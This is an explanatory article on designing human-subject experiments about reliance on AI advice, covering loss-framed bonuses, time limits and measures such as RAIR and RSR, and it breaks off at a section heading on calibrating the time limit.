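# Simulating high stakes in decision experiments with time limits and loss-framed bonuses

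## What the method imitates, and how reliance on AI advice is measured

Experimenters simulate high stakes in decision experiments by setting a short time limit and paying a bonus that shrinks with each error. They hope the pressure resembles what a doctor or a loan officer feels when a mistake would do serious harm. Some researchers who study how people use advice from artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted this method because hospitals, lenders and courts now use such advice for decisions that an experiment could not reproduce with real consequences.

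A laboratory cannot risk a patient's life or a person's savings to see how somebody decides. Most participants are members of the public who work through a set of small problems on a screen. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. Participants who collect the same flat fee for right and wrong answers have little reason to care about errors. A serious story around the task does not solve this problem, because someone who misreads an invented patient's scan still loses nothing. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, observes that studies with high-stakes tasks have lacked real or perceived consequences for participants.

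### High stakes and their laboratory substitutes

The stakes of a decision are what the decision maker or someone else could gain or lose by it. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) call a decision high-stakes when it could bring large financial or emotional losses and would cost a great deal to reverse. Their example is a homeowner deciding whether to buy flood insurance for a house beside a river that seldom floods. The homeowner will probably never need the insurance, but could lose the house and cannot buy the policy once the water has risen.

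According to the research that Kunreuther and colleagues reviewed, the prospect of a catastrophic error does little to stop people from using rules of thumb. They still neglect probabilities, copy what others have done, or pass the decision to someone else. People who feel unable to judge for themselves might treat an AI's recommendation as a way of copying or delegating.

An experimenter with a modest budget can imitate some of the pressure of high stakes with money and a time limit, though much of what makes real stakes heavy can't be reproduced in a laboratory. The money is usually a loss-framed bonus, which is performance pay described as a sum the participant already holds and loses part of with each error. Suppose there are 20 questions. One group starts with nothing and earns 50 cents for each right answer, while another starts with $10 and loses 50 cents for each wrong one. A participant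 with 14 right answers leaves with $7 in either group, so the schemes are payoff-equivalent and differ only in wording. Experimenters prefer to describe the bonus in terms of deductions because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If participants are loss-averse, they should feel more pressure when errors reduce a $10 bonus than when right answers add to one that starts at zero. Haduong and Smith (2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, base their use of deductions on earlier research that found stronger pressure from incentives framed as losses.

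A short time limit reduces deliberation by making people skip things they would otherwise do, such as rereading the material or looking for evidence against their first impression. Strictly speaking, a limit creates time pressure only if it is short enough to change how people decide, so a visible clock is not enough if everyone finishes well before it runs out. Stress has a similar effect, according to the studies that Kunreuther and colleagues collected, in that people under stress attend to fewer cues and simplify more. It is unclear whether this makes their decisions worse. Attending to fewer cues can help when the most obvious cues are also the reliable ones, but it hurts when a good answer depends on taking everything into account.

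None of this firmly predicts how time limits and loss-framed bonuses will affect the use of AI advice. Participants can save time either by accepting the AI's answer or by keeping their own, because checking a contrary recommendation is the slow part. Fear of a deduction might lead them to examine the advice more closely, or to follow it so that they feel less responsible for the answer. Haduong and Smith expected loss-framed bonuses to improve the use of advice and time limits to worsen it.

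*Trusting the Face of AI* (Jinks and Volosiuk, 2024), a paper for a university course, credits Haduong and Smith with showing that the two pressures combined increase reliance on AI. This claim is in dispute because Haduong and Smith's 2024 experiments had no time limit and their 2025 experiment applied the pressures in separate conditions. Testing the claim against the experimental record first requires an exact definition of "increase reliance".

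### The judge-adviser procedure

Researchers in this field use "reliance" to mean how far a person's final answers follow the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a person may distrust an adviser and still follow its advice because they have nothing better to go on.

To observe reliance, most experimenters borrow a procedure that psychologists developed for advice between people. One person, the judge, has to decide, and an adviser offers an opinion. In the AI version the participant is the judge. The 2025 experiment by Haduong and Smith used hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half invented by paid writers, and each item ran as follows:

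1. The participant reads a review, answers "genuine" or "deceptive", and rates his or her confidence on a seven-point scale.
2. The AI's answer appears, for some participants together with an explanation.
3. The participant confirms or changes the answer and rates confidence again.
4. The next review appears, with no word on whether the answer was right.

The procedure is useful because participants give a first answer before they see the advice. If they saw the advice at once and agreed with it, researchers couldn't tell whether they had followed it or would have reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies collected an answer before the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied the procedure to advice from large language models, the systems that generate text in reply to questions, and measured the same kinds of switching and holding firm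 described below.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) raises two reasonable objections to asking participants for a first answer. Many real decision makers never form an independent judgment before they see the AI's, and people who have committed to a first answer may anchor on it. The procedure may therefore understate how much people would rely on advice they saw from the start. Johnson used a variant that may reduce the problem. Participants diagnosed a whole series of images without AI, then saw the same images in a different order with the AI's suggestions, and pilot tests indicated that they did not notice the repetition.

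### Four measures

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) excludes the four in which the AI agrees with the participant's first answer. A participant who then keeps that answer gives no evidence of relying on either the AI or their original judgment, and one who changes it is relying on neither.

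That leaves the disagreements:

| First answer | AI advice | What the participant does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Wrong (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Wrong (over-reliance) |

Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measure it with two ratios. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both alongside the simpler switching rate. Studies that ask for a number instead of a choice measure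 reliance with the weight of advice.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Switching rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the first answer differed from the AI's |
| RAIR | switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right |
| RSR | first answers kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong |
| Weight of advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's advice − first answer) |

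The weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that two cities lie 200 km apart, hears 300 from the AI and settles on 240 has moved 40 of a possible 100 km, a weight of 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The description can thus change the result a good deal, so an experimenter has to describe the AI in the same words to every group. For a yes-or-no question, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over all disagreements equals the switching rate.

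Neither the weight of advice nor the switching rate accounts for whether the advice was right. Some studies report an even cruder measure, the share of final answers that match the AI's. A participant whose initial answers match the AI's in 60% of cases, and who never changes an answer, scores 60% on this measure without having relied on the AI.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. This could happen in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which asked participants to choose among three diagnoses: a common cold, influenza and dengue. Such cases count toward the switching rate but not toward RAIR or RSR.

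### A worked example

Take 100 cases in which the person and the AI disagree. In 50 the person begins wrong and the AI is right; in the other 50 the person begins right and the AI is wrong. The experimenter runs the set once without pressure and once with it, and obtains these invented results:

| | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong, switched to the right advice | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
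| Began right, kept the right answer | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Began right, switched to the wrong advice | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| RAIR | 20% | 30% |
| RSR | 90% | 80% |
| Switching rate | 15% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 55% | 55% |

Under pressure the participants switched 25 times instead of 15, so reliance rose by two thirds, but accuracy did not change. They corrected five more errors with the AI's help and gave up five more right answers because of it, leaving 55 of the 100 final answers right in each run. An author who reported only the switching rate could truthfully write that pressure increased reliance on AI, and one who reported only RAIR could write that pressure made people better at accepting good advice, but either report would mislead readers about what happened.

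Whether the participants became worse at telling good advice from bad depends on the measure. The difference between how often they took right advice and how often they took wrong advice stayed at ten percentage points (20% against 10%, then 30% against 20%). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses the ratio of those two rates, which fell from 2 to 1.5. A researcher should choose between the two measures before seeing the data, and should publish the underlying counts whichever one they choose.

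Published results show why both RAIR and RSR are needed. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 participants who received plain advice on hotel reviews had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But an RSR of about 72% means that participants switched to wrong advice in about 28% of the relevant cases, and they switched to right advice in about 30%, so on average they hardly discriminated between the two and mostly kept their original answers. Another 99 participants saw the advice with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Their RAIR was 38.87% and their RSR 69.45%. The rise in RAIR only just reached the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05), while the change in RSR could easily be chance. This looks more like a real improvement than anything in the invented example,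 because people took more good advice without clearly taking more bad advice.

A recent experiment comes closer to the invented pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations in words. Participants followed the advice more often when it came with explanations, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The share of appropriate decisions still rose, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. According to the paper, that gain should not be read as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People who follow advice more often, without judging it any better, will score higher whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

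### What to fix before adding pressure

The AI's accuracy on the chosen items comes first, because it determines how a given change in behaviour affects final accuracy. If the percentages from the worked example stay the same but the AI is right in 80 of the 100 disagreements instead of 50, final accuracy is 34% without pressure (16 right switches and 18 right answers kept) and 40% with it. If the AI is right in only 20, accuracy falls from 76% to 70% under pressure. Participants behave identically in all three versions, so whether pressure appears neutral, helpful or harmful depends on which items the experimenter selected.

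Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general rule for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong in a two-option task. If the AI is right in a share *a* of all cases and the person follows it in a share *r*, the expected accuracy is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *r*. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following it in 90% of cases instead of 50% raises expected accuracy from 50% to 66%, even though the person is no better at judging the advice. At *a* = 50%, the rate of following has no effect on expected accuracy. The formula does not hold for people who have some ability to tell right advice from wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their final accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%.

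This is a good argument for using a balanced set of items, and several experimenters do. In their hotel-review study, Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that classified 86% of reviews correctly, but they picked each participant's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half. Haduong and Smith balanced their 24 reviews too. A balanced set also provides enough cases of both correct and wrong advice. An AI that is right on 36 of 40 items gives wrong advice on only four, and only those where the person's initial answer was right count towards RSR.

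Even a balanced set of reviews can yield too few usable cases to measure each participant's RAIR well. In the 2025 experiment, each participant saw eight reviews per pressure condition, four with right advice and four with wrong advice. Unaided, people judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time. If their errors fall at random, participants start out wrong on fewer than two of the four reviews with right advice on average, and about one participant in eleven starts out wrong on none of them and so has no RAIR in that condition. More reviews per condition would help, as would statistically modeling individual decisions, as Johnson did for part of his analysis, instead of calculating a ratio for each person.

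However, an AI that is wrong half the time is unlike anything an employer would install. The quality of the AI also affects how people rely on it. Studies that Schoeffer and colleagues cite found that people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. An experimenter who wants a realistic AI can use unequal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, provided they keep the share of right advice the same in every condition and report RAIR and RSR separately.

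Task difficulty needs the same treatment. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks with stronger over-reliance, and lists time pressure among the other influences on reliance. If the items under the time limit are also harder, researchers can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of time pressure. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers often ignore difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance. Haduong and Smith randomly assigned items to conditions, which deals with this problem within one experiment but doesn't settle how hard the task should be.

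The hotel reviews are a questionable choice of task because people who cannot tell an invented review from a genuine one have little basis for judging the advice either, and pressure can hardly damage an ability they lack. Haduong and Smith favoured the reviews partly because performance near chance keeps prior skill from distorting the results. A task on which people do clearly better than chance, but still make plenty of errors, leaves room for discernment to rise or fall. How much people rely on AI before pressure is added can also differ greatly between tasks. The low-stakes group in Johnson's experiment, who diagnosed pictures of invented block creatures with an AI that was right on 28 of 40, had a median RAIR of 0.61 and a median RSR of 0.42, close to the reverse of the hotel-review figures. A finding that pressure makes people follow AI more may therefore mean something different for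 participants who begin by ignoring its advice than for those who already defer to it.

Pressure can also alter the measures by changing people's first answers. Suppose a time limit makes people careless before they see any advice. They then get some items wrong that they would normally have known, and these items enter the RAIR calculation. When the AI is right on such items, people will easily switch to its answer, so RAIR may rise even though nobody's attitude to the AI has changed. Studies should therefore always report the accuracy of first answers in each condition alongside RAIR and RSR. Collecting first answers in a separate opening round, as in Johnson's design, would also let an experimenter apply the pressure only once the advice appears.

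Feedback is easier to control but also easier to overlook. Schemmer and colleagues, like Haduong and Smith, told participants whether they had been right on two practice items and gave no feedback after that. With feedback on every item, participants would have learned how often the AI was right, and their reliance on the last item would have reflected this as well as the pressure. Loss-framed bonuses make feedback hard to avoid, because a balance that drops after an error shows participants that they were wrong. Jinks and Volosiuk showed participants their earnings after every trial of the test phase. If experimenters show each deduction immediately so that participants feel the loss, participants will also learn about the AI, so the comparison group should get the same running feedback on right and wrong answers.

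## Designing a bonus framed as a loss

An experimenter who replaces a flat fee with a loss-framed bonus usually changes three things at once. Pay starts to depend on performance, each error acquires a price, and the instructions describe that price as a loss. Any of the three could alter how people use advice, but only the description appeals directly to loss aversion. To find out which one mattered, a researcher needs groups that differ in one respect at a time. With eight items, they could look like this:

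| Pay scheme | 8 right | 6 right | 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Earn $0.50 per correct answer | $4.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Hold $4.00 and lose $0.50 per error | $4.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Hold $8.00 and lose $1.00 per error | $8.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 |

Any difference in results between the fixed payment and "earn $0.50" comes from tying pay to performance. "Earn $0.50" and "hold $4.00" pay the same amount for the same performance, so a difference in results between them can come only from the wording. The two schemes with deductions use the same wording but deduct different amounts for an error. They also differ in average earnings, which an experimenter can even out by lowering the flat participation fee in the $8.00 group.

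Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, point out that the two contracts pay the same only if the worker's output does not exceed the amount that earns the full starting sum. In a test with a fixed number of questions, nobody can exceed that amount, so traditional economic theory predicts equal effort under both wordings.

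### Setting the terms

The simplest starting sum is the deduction for each wrong answer multiplied by the number of questions, because it runs out only if a participant gets everything wrong. But someone who starts with $4.00 for eight questions may infer that a competent person gets all eight right, and may try harder to meet that standard even without being loss-averse. Ferraro and Tracy raise this possibility about their own results. An experimenter can reduce the problem by telling the group whose bonus is framed as a gain that they can earn up to $4.00.

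It may also matter whether participants receive the money before they start. In the studies that Ferraro and Tracy pooled, loss framing raised output by 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely individual results vary) when workers received the money in advance and by 0.08 SD when they only heard about it. That difference could be chance (p = 0.20). In their own laboratory experiment, Ferraro and Tracy gave each participant in the loss-framed round $25.00 in cash. Participants had four minutes to count the ones in grids of zeros and ones, and gave back $0.25 for every grid short of 100. Handling the cash required many staff, and the researchers discarded two sessions because they had too few.

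The average participant completed about 30 grids and so returned roughly $17.50 of the $25.00. People may not see money as theirs if they can tell they will have to return most of it. Ferraro and Tracy cite earlier work suggesting that loss framing can fail when the goal is out of reach. Online experimenters can't hand out cash, but they can at least choose a sum that participants have a fair chance of keeping and display it as a balance from the start.

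The deduction per error determines how much a careful answer is worth, and in most experiments that is very little. Suppose a participant spends another minute on a hotel review, which raises the chance of a right answer from 55% to 60%. The extra minute saves 2.5 cents on average with a deduction of $0.50, and 4 cents with a deduction of $0.80. At the wage of $20 an hour that Haduong and Smith guaranteed in 2024, a minute is worth 33 cents. Participants who calculated this way would hurry through the task under either deduction. If small deductions make people more careful, people must care about errors, or about losing money, more than the sums justify.

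Large deductions can also use up the bonus before the task ends. Experimenters usually stop the bonus at zero because they can't realistically charge participants, so any further errors cost nothing. This matters little if few participants reach zero, but if many do, the advertised deduction greatly overstates the incentive.

Feedback determines whether participants know how much they have left. If they see the balance fall to zero, they have no financial reason to take care over the remaining items. If they see nothing until the end, they may stay careful, but they can only imagine losses during the task. Showing the balance between blocks is a reasonable compromise, though what people learn from it about the AI will carry over into the next block. Repetition may also be a problem, since one study that Ferraro and Tracy cite could not detect loss aversion among people who experienced gains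 and losses repeatedly.

The wording should make the loss clear without adding anything else. "You hold $4.00" suggests possession more strongly than "you could receive a bonus of $4.00". Both groups should see texts of similar length with equally prominent reminders. Neither should see a label such as "high stakes", which might affect behaviour by itself. A short comprehension question, such as how much someone with six right answers would earn, shows whether participants understood the scheme. The correct answer is $3.00 in both 50-cent groups.

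Haduong and Smith's 2024 paper shows how easily reminders can vary. Their second experiment added explanations to the AI's advice. It also added a yellow alert about how errors would reduce participants' potential bonus. The researchers say this alert was not on the page in the first experiment, so comparing the two experiments mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of a more prominent loss.

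The last choice is how to combine the bonus with the minimum wage that an ethics board may require. An experimenter can pay the full wage as a flat sum and add the bonus to it, so that any deduction from the bonus lowers total pay. Paying a lower base and topping up anyone who falls short of the minimum costs less, but the top-up can cancel the incentive. With a base payment of $5, a bonus of up to $3 and a guaranteed total of $10, a participant who keeps the whole bonus gets a $2 top-up and one who loses it all gets a $5 top-up, so both leave with $10. Participants who understand the guarantee know that errors won't reduce their pay.

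### Haduong and Smith's 2024 scheme

Crowd workers in the 2024 experiments received base pay of $5 for about half an hour. One group received fixed pay. The other group judged two blocks of eight reviews under different loss-framed bonuses. The bonus was $2.00 minus $0.80 per error in the "high-stakes" block and $1.00 minus $0.10 per error in the "low-stakes" block.

| Errors in a block of eight | High-stakes bonus | Low-stakes bonus |
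|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 | $1.20 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 3 | $0 | $0.70 |
| 4 | $0 | $0.60 |
| 8 | $0 | $0.20 |

Participants lost the entire high-stakes bonus if they made three errors. Someone guessing with a 50% chance of being right on each of the eight items would lose it all 85.5% of the time. Participants in the first experiment did about as well as guessing, with 48% of their final answers in that block correct. Framed as a gain, the same bonus would pay $0.40 for six right answers, $1.20 for seven and $2.00 for eight, so it rewarded only almost perfect scores on a task that most people could barely do.

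The floor also removed most of the difference between the blocks in what an error costs a guesser. In the high-stakes block, an error costs a guesser the full $0.80 only if they make at most one error on the other seven items, which has a probability of about 6%. It costs $0.40 if they make exactly two other errors (about 16%) and nothing if they make more (about 77%). The average cost is 11.6 cents, against 10 cents in the low-stakes block. Guessers even earn less on average in the high-stakes block (about 9 cents) than in the low-stakes block (about 60 cents).

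Participants probably didn't see it this way, because they received no feedback and may have thought they were doing well. Someone who is right 75% of the time would lose an average of $0.48 per error under the high-stakes scheme, and anyone who looked only at the instructions would have seen a deduction eight times as large as in the other block. The scheme may therefore have put real pressure on people who overestimated themselves, but the strength of that pressure depended on how good participants believed they were, which the experiment didn't measure. A starting sum of $6.40 would have made every error in the block cost $0.80, whatever the participant's skill.

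To guarantee a wage of $20 an hour, Haduong and Smith gave everybody a flat $5 on top of the base. They report a total of $10, so it is unclear whether participants also received the bonuses they had earned. If they did, the most anyone could lose through errors was $2.80, the full $2.00 in one block and $0.80 in the other. A separate gamble in the closing survey, unrelated to the reviews, could pay up to $3.85.

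The experiment can't show whether loss framing caused any effect this scheme had on the use of advice, because the fixed-pay group differed from the other group both in whether performance affected pay and in whether the instructions mentioned losses. The high-stakes and low-stakes blocks both used deductions, so comparing them only tests the effect of different amounts. Haduong and Smith nevertheless describe their result as an effect of pressure through monetary loss aversion. To support that, they would have needed a third group that earned the same bonuses described as gains.

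### The 2025 scheme

In their 2025 experiment, Haduong and Smith dropped fixed pay. Participants earned $0.50 per correct answer in both the baseline and pressure conditions, but in the pressure condition they also lost $0.80 per error. Pay therefore depended on performance in both conditions, which removes one ambiguity of the earlier design.

The deduction changed the incentives as well as the wording. The difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer grew from $0.50 to $1.30, so an error cost 2.6 times as much, and expected earnings fell. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, the average payment per item under pressure is 0.50*p* − 0.80(1 − *p*) dollars, which is zero when *p* is about 61.5%. Below that accuracy, participants lose money on average with each answer. Someone who is right 55% of the time, roughly the usual rate on these reviews, can expect to lose $0.68 over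 eight items in the pressure condition and to gain $2.20 in the baseline.

A participant in that position has reason to be discouraged as well as careful. If the experiment had allowed people to skip items, most of them would have done best to skip every one. Discouragement could reduce effort when the experimenter expects the deduction to increase it, and the experimenter could not tell from the final answers alone whether a participant was discouraged or had panicked.

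The experimenter could have separated the frame from the amount. Earning $0.50 per right answer and losing $0.80 per error over eight items is the same as starting with $4.00 and losing $1.30 per error. Suppose each participant also receives a flat $10. An equivalent scheme in gain wording would reduce the flat payment to $3.60 and pay $1.30 for each right answer. Both versions pay $14.00 for eight right answers and $3.60 for none. With the original baseline as a third condition, the experimenter could compare $0.50 with $1.30 in gain wording to measure the effect of a larger gap between right and wrong answers, then compare the two $1.30 schemes to measure the effect of the loss frame. The instructions would still have to state the lower flat payment, which might feel like a loss to participants.

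### Effects of loss framing on effort

The expectation that deductions motivate people more than equivalent rewards comes largely from experiments on effort. *Bonus versus penalty* (de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an early study in which participants chose more effort under a $30 salary with a $10 penalty for missing a target than under a $20 salary with a $10 bonus for meeting it. Across that study and two other laboratory papers, the average advantage of the penalty was 0.51 SD, a large effect for a change of wording.

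De Quidt and colleagues then tested the effect on 853 crowd workers, who had ten minutes to encode words as numbers. Some could earn $0.50 plus a $1.50 bonus if they reached a target, and others $2.00 minus a $1.50 penalty if they missed it. Some knew the target in advance, while the rest knew only that it came from the average performance in an earlier study. With a known target, the penalty group encoded 38 words on average and the bonus group 39. With an unknown target, the penalty group encoded 41 and the bonus group 40. Neither difference was statistically significant. With the unknown target, the experiment had a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 0.51 SD of the earlier studies.

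The researchers also ran a group with a flat payment of $0.50, and those workers produced much less. So crowd workers responded to performance pay, even in small amounts, but not measurably to whether the instructions called it a bonus or a penalty. Haduong and Smith's 2024 experiments recruited from the same online marketplace and compared a loss-framed bonus with fixed pay. One would expect performance pay alone to produce a difference between those two groups.

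In a 2012 study, Hossain and List tested loss framing in a factory. Inspectors worked under contracts that framed the bonus as a gain or a loss for four weeks, and teams of production workers did so for eight or sixteen. De Quidt and colleagues count it among the studies that found an advantage for loss framing. Its length makes it valuable, because most experiments on loss framing observe people for less than two hours and may capture a reaction that fades.

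Ferraro and Tracy's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, covers the factory results and 24 other estimates, for a total of 26 experiments. Twenty-one of them reported higher productivity under loss framing. The pooled effects differ greatly by setting:

| Setting | Pooled effect of loss framing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 SD | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory methods used in the field | 0.21 SD | −0.01 to 0.43 |
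| Field | 0.02 SD | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| All experiments | 0.16 SD | 0.05 to 0.27 |

Ferraro and Tracy give reasons to doubt that loss framing works in the laboratory, which is where it is needed here. The laboratory studies were small, with a median of 114 participants compared with 236 in the field, and small studies reach statistical significance only when they happen to produce large estimates. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the published average will be too high. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies from the lopsided pattern of the published ones, reduces the estimated laboratory effect to 0.02 SD. The corrected interval runs from −0.19 to 0.23, so a modest effect remains possible.

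The pooled figure also depends on studies that are easy to overlook. One laboratory experiment appeared in a government report, and another had a title and abstract about cheating. Without those two, the laboratory effect rises from 0.33 to 0.52 SD. Classifying studies as laboratory or field also takes some judgment. Bulte, List and van Soest, in *Toward an Understanding of the Welfare Effects of Nudges*, reported that loss framing raised output among 1,000 workers in Uganda and called their study a field experiment. Ferraro and Tracy classified a bean-sorting experiment by the same researchers as a laboratory study because its ethics protocol specified data collection in a laboratory.

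Their own grid-counting experiment is probably the best guide for planning a new study. It used cash in hand and two payoff-equivalent contracts, and all 268 students worked under both. They completed an average of 30.17 grids under the loss-framed contract and 29.26 under the other, a difference of 0.12 SD. An experiment with separate groups would need roughly 1,100 participants in each to detect an effect of that size with 80% power at the 5% significance level. In the first of Haduong and Smith's 2024 experiments, the analysis covered 40 people on fixed pay and 45 on performance pay, enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 SD. An experiment needs considerably fewer participants if each person works under both contracts, but they then notice the change of wording.

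Studies of loss-framed bonuses mostly measure quantities such as words encoded or grids counted. Trying harder nearly always raises those numbers, but it may do little for someone who doesn't know how to recognise a fake review. Ferraro and Tracy mention studies suggesting that loss framing may be ineffective when success requires special knowledge. Evidence on effort is therefore a weak guide to whether loss framing will help people tell good advice from bad.

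### Differences between people

People vary a good deal in how they respond to loss wording, which average effects don't show. After Ferraro and Tracy's students had tried both contracts, they chose one for a further round. About two thirds preferred the gain wording, 22% preferred the loss wording and 13% had no preference. The students who preferred the loss wording completed about 3.5 more grids under it than under the gain wording. For everyone else, the estimated effect was 0.2 grids, indistinguishable from zero. The students who benefited had been less productive than the others under the gain wording, and the threat of deductions only raised them to the others' level.

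Loss aversion may not explain this pattern. People who know they tend to slack might choose a penalty to discipline themselves, much as people set themselves deadlines. De Quidt and colleagues tested the role of loss aversion more directly by offering each worker six gambles, each with an even chance of winning $1.00 or losing an amount between $0.20 and $1.20. People who refuse most of these gambles are more loss-averse, but the penalty wording had no detectable effect even on the most loss-averse workers.

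The survey in Haduong and Smith's 2024 experiments asked participants to choose between safer and riskier gambles, but the worst outcome of any gamble was a gain of $0.10, so it measured caution about risk and not loss aversion. Its scores were nearly useless for predicting how participants used the advice. Researchers who want to attribute an effect to loss aversion should include gambles with real losses, preferably before the main task so that the bonus deductions don't influence the choices.

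Deductions can also put people off or change their behaviour in unwanted ways. According to IZA World of Labor, an online series of research summaries, workers see penalty contracts as more unfair and controlling than bonus contracts, and there is some evidence that emphasising losses leads to more cheating. *The negative consequences of loss-framed performance incentives*, by Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, reports a field experiment at 294 car dealerships. Dealers who received bonuses in advance that they might have to repay sold 5% fewer vehicles than dealers with financially identical bonuses paid afterwards. In a later version of the paper, the researchers describe the estimates as somewhat imprecise but still see strong signs of harm, which they attribute partly to the prepaid bonus giving dealers more reason to game the targets.

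Evidence on whether people avoid such contracts is mixed. In de Quidt's *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2014), crowd workers were 25% more likely to accept a job with a penalty contract than one with an equivalent bonus. Ferraro and Tracy suspect that some accepted out of curiosity about an unfamiliar contract. Their own students, by contrast, had tried both contracts before choosing.

In an online study of AI advice, participants might game the bonus by asking another AI system for the answers, or leave because they resent the deductions. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions in 2024 because participants failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI for the written questions. If a loss-framed bonus makes any of these problems more common, the people who remain in that group will no longer be comparable with those in the other group. Experimenters should report how many participants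 quit and how many they excluded under each pay scheme, and check whether the results hold when they put the excluded participants back in.

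## Setting the time limit

A time limit consists of a number of seconds and a penalty for exceeding it. With a hard cut-off, the screen moves on and the participant can no longer answer. With a soft deadline, late participants can still answer but forfeit the bonus for that item. An experimenter can also set no deadline and reduce the reward with every second.

### What happens when time runs out

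A hard cut-off forces everyone to be quick, but it leaves some answers missing, and the experimenter has to decide what a missing answer costs. If a time-out costs nothing, participants with a loss-framed bonus can keep all of it by never answering. Buser, van Veldhuizen and Zhong (2022), in *Time Pressure Preferences*, avoided this by treating time-outs as errors. Their 209 participants started each round of ten number puzzles with €10 and lost €1 for every puzzle they got wrong or did not finish. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, set a harsher penalty. Their participants chose between gambles, and anyone whose payment depended on a missed choice received the worst outcome either gamble could have produced.

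A soft deadline lets researchers keep late answers, which is useful in research on advice. But participants who miss the deadline lose the bonus, so they have no financial reason to take care. Taking away only half the bonus would preserve some incentive, because a late right answer would still pay more than a late wrong one.

A shrinking reward lets participants weigh speed against accuracy. Suppose a right answer pays 60 cents minus one cent per second. After 20 seconds the reward is 40 cents, and someone with a 60% chance of being right can expect 24 cents. After 30 seconds the reward is 30 cents, so the extra ten seconds increase expected earnings only if they raise the chance of being right above 80%. Buser and colleagues cite an experiment by Kocher and Sutter in which rewards that fell with time made people decide much faster without harming their decisions. That is a drawback for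 an experimenter who wants to test whether haste harms decisions. Participants also settle on different speeds, so the pressure varies from person to person.

### One limit or two, and for whom

In the judge-adviser procedure, one time limit can cover the whole trial, or the first answer and the response to advice can have separate limits. A limit on the whole trial is closer to a real deadline, but it lets participants use up their time before the advice appears. Someone who spends 25 of 30 seconds on the first answer has five seconds left to consider the AI's answer, and may ignore good advice because they don't have time to read it.

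Kocher and colleagues observed a similar problem when they set one limit for each block of 12 choices. Of their 379 participants, 90 ran out of time in at least one block. They spent a long time on the early choices and then had to rush, and only 19 of the 90 answered the last choice in the second block. A separate limit for each choice prevents this. In a study of how pressure affects the use of advice, it is probably best to set a generous limit, or none, for the first answer and a tight limit that starts when the advice appears, so that haste doesn't change the first answer.

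The same time limit puts very different pressure on different people. Suppose a typical participant takes 30 seconds per item, a fairly slow one 45 and a fairly fast one 20, and each person's times vary moderately from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale). A 30-second limit would then cut short about 91% of the slow person's answers and 9% of the fast person's.

In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, Wegier and Spaniol (2015) gave each participant a personal time limit because a pilot had shown large differences between participants. They timed ten practice choices and set the limit at the 75th percentile, the time within which the person had made about three quarters of them. This evens out the pressure, but ten choices give only a rough estimate, and participants who know the purpose of the practice can stall to get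 a longer limit. A common limit is easier to describe and repeat, and random assignment spreads slow and fast people across the conditions. Personal limits make more sense when a common one would put many participants under no pressure and cause many others to run out of time.

### Calibrating the limit

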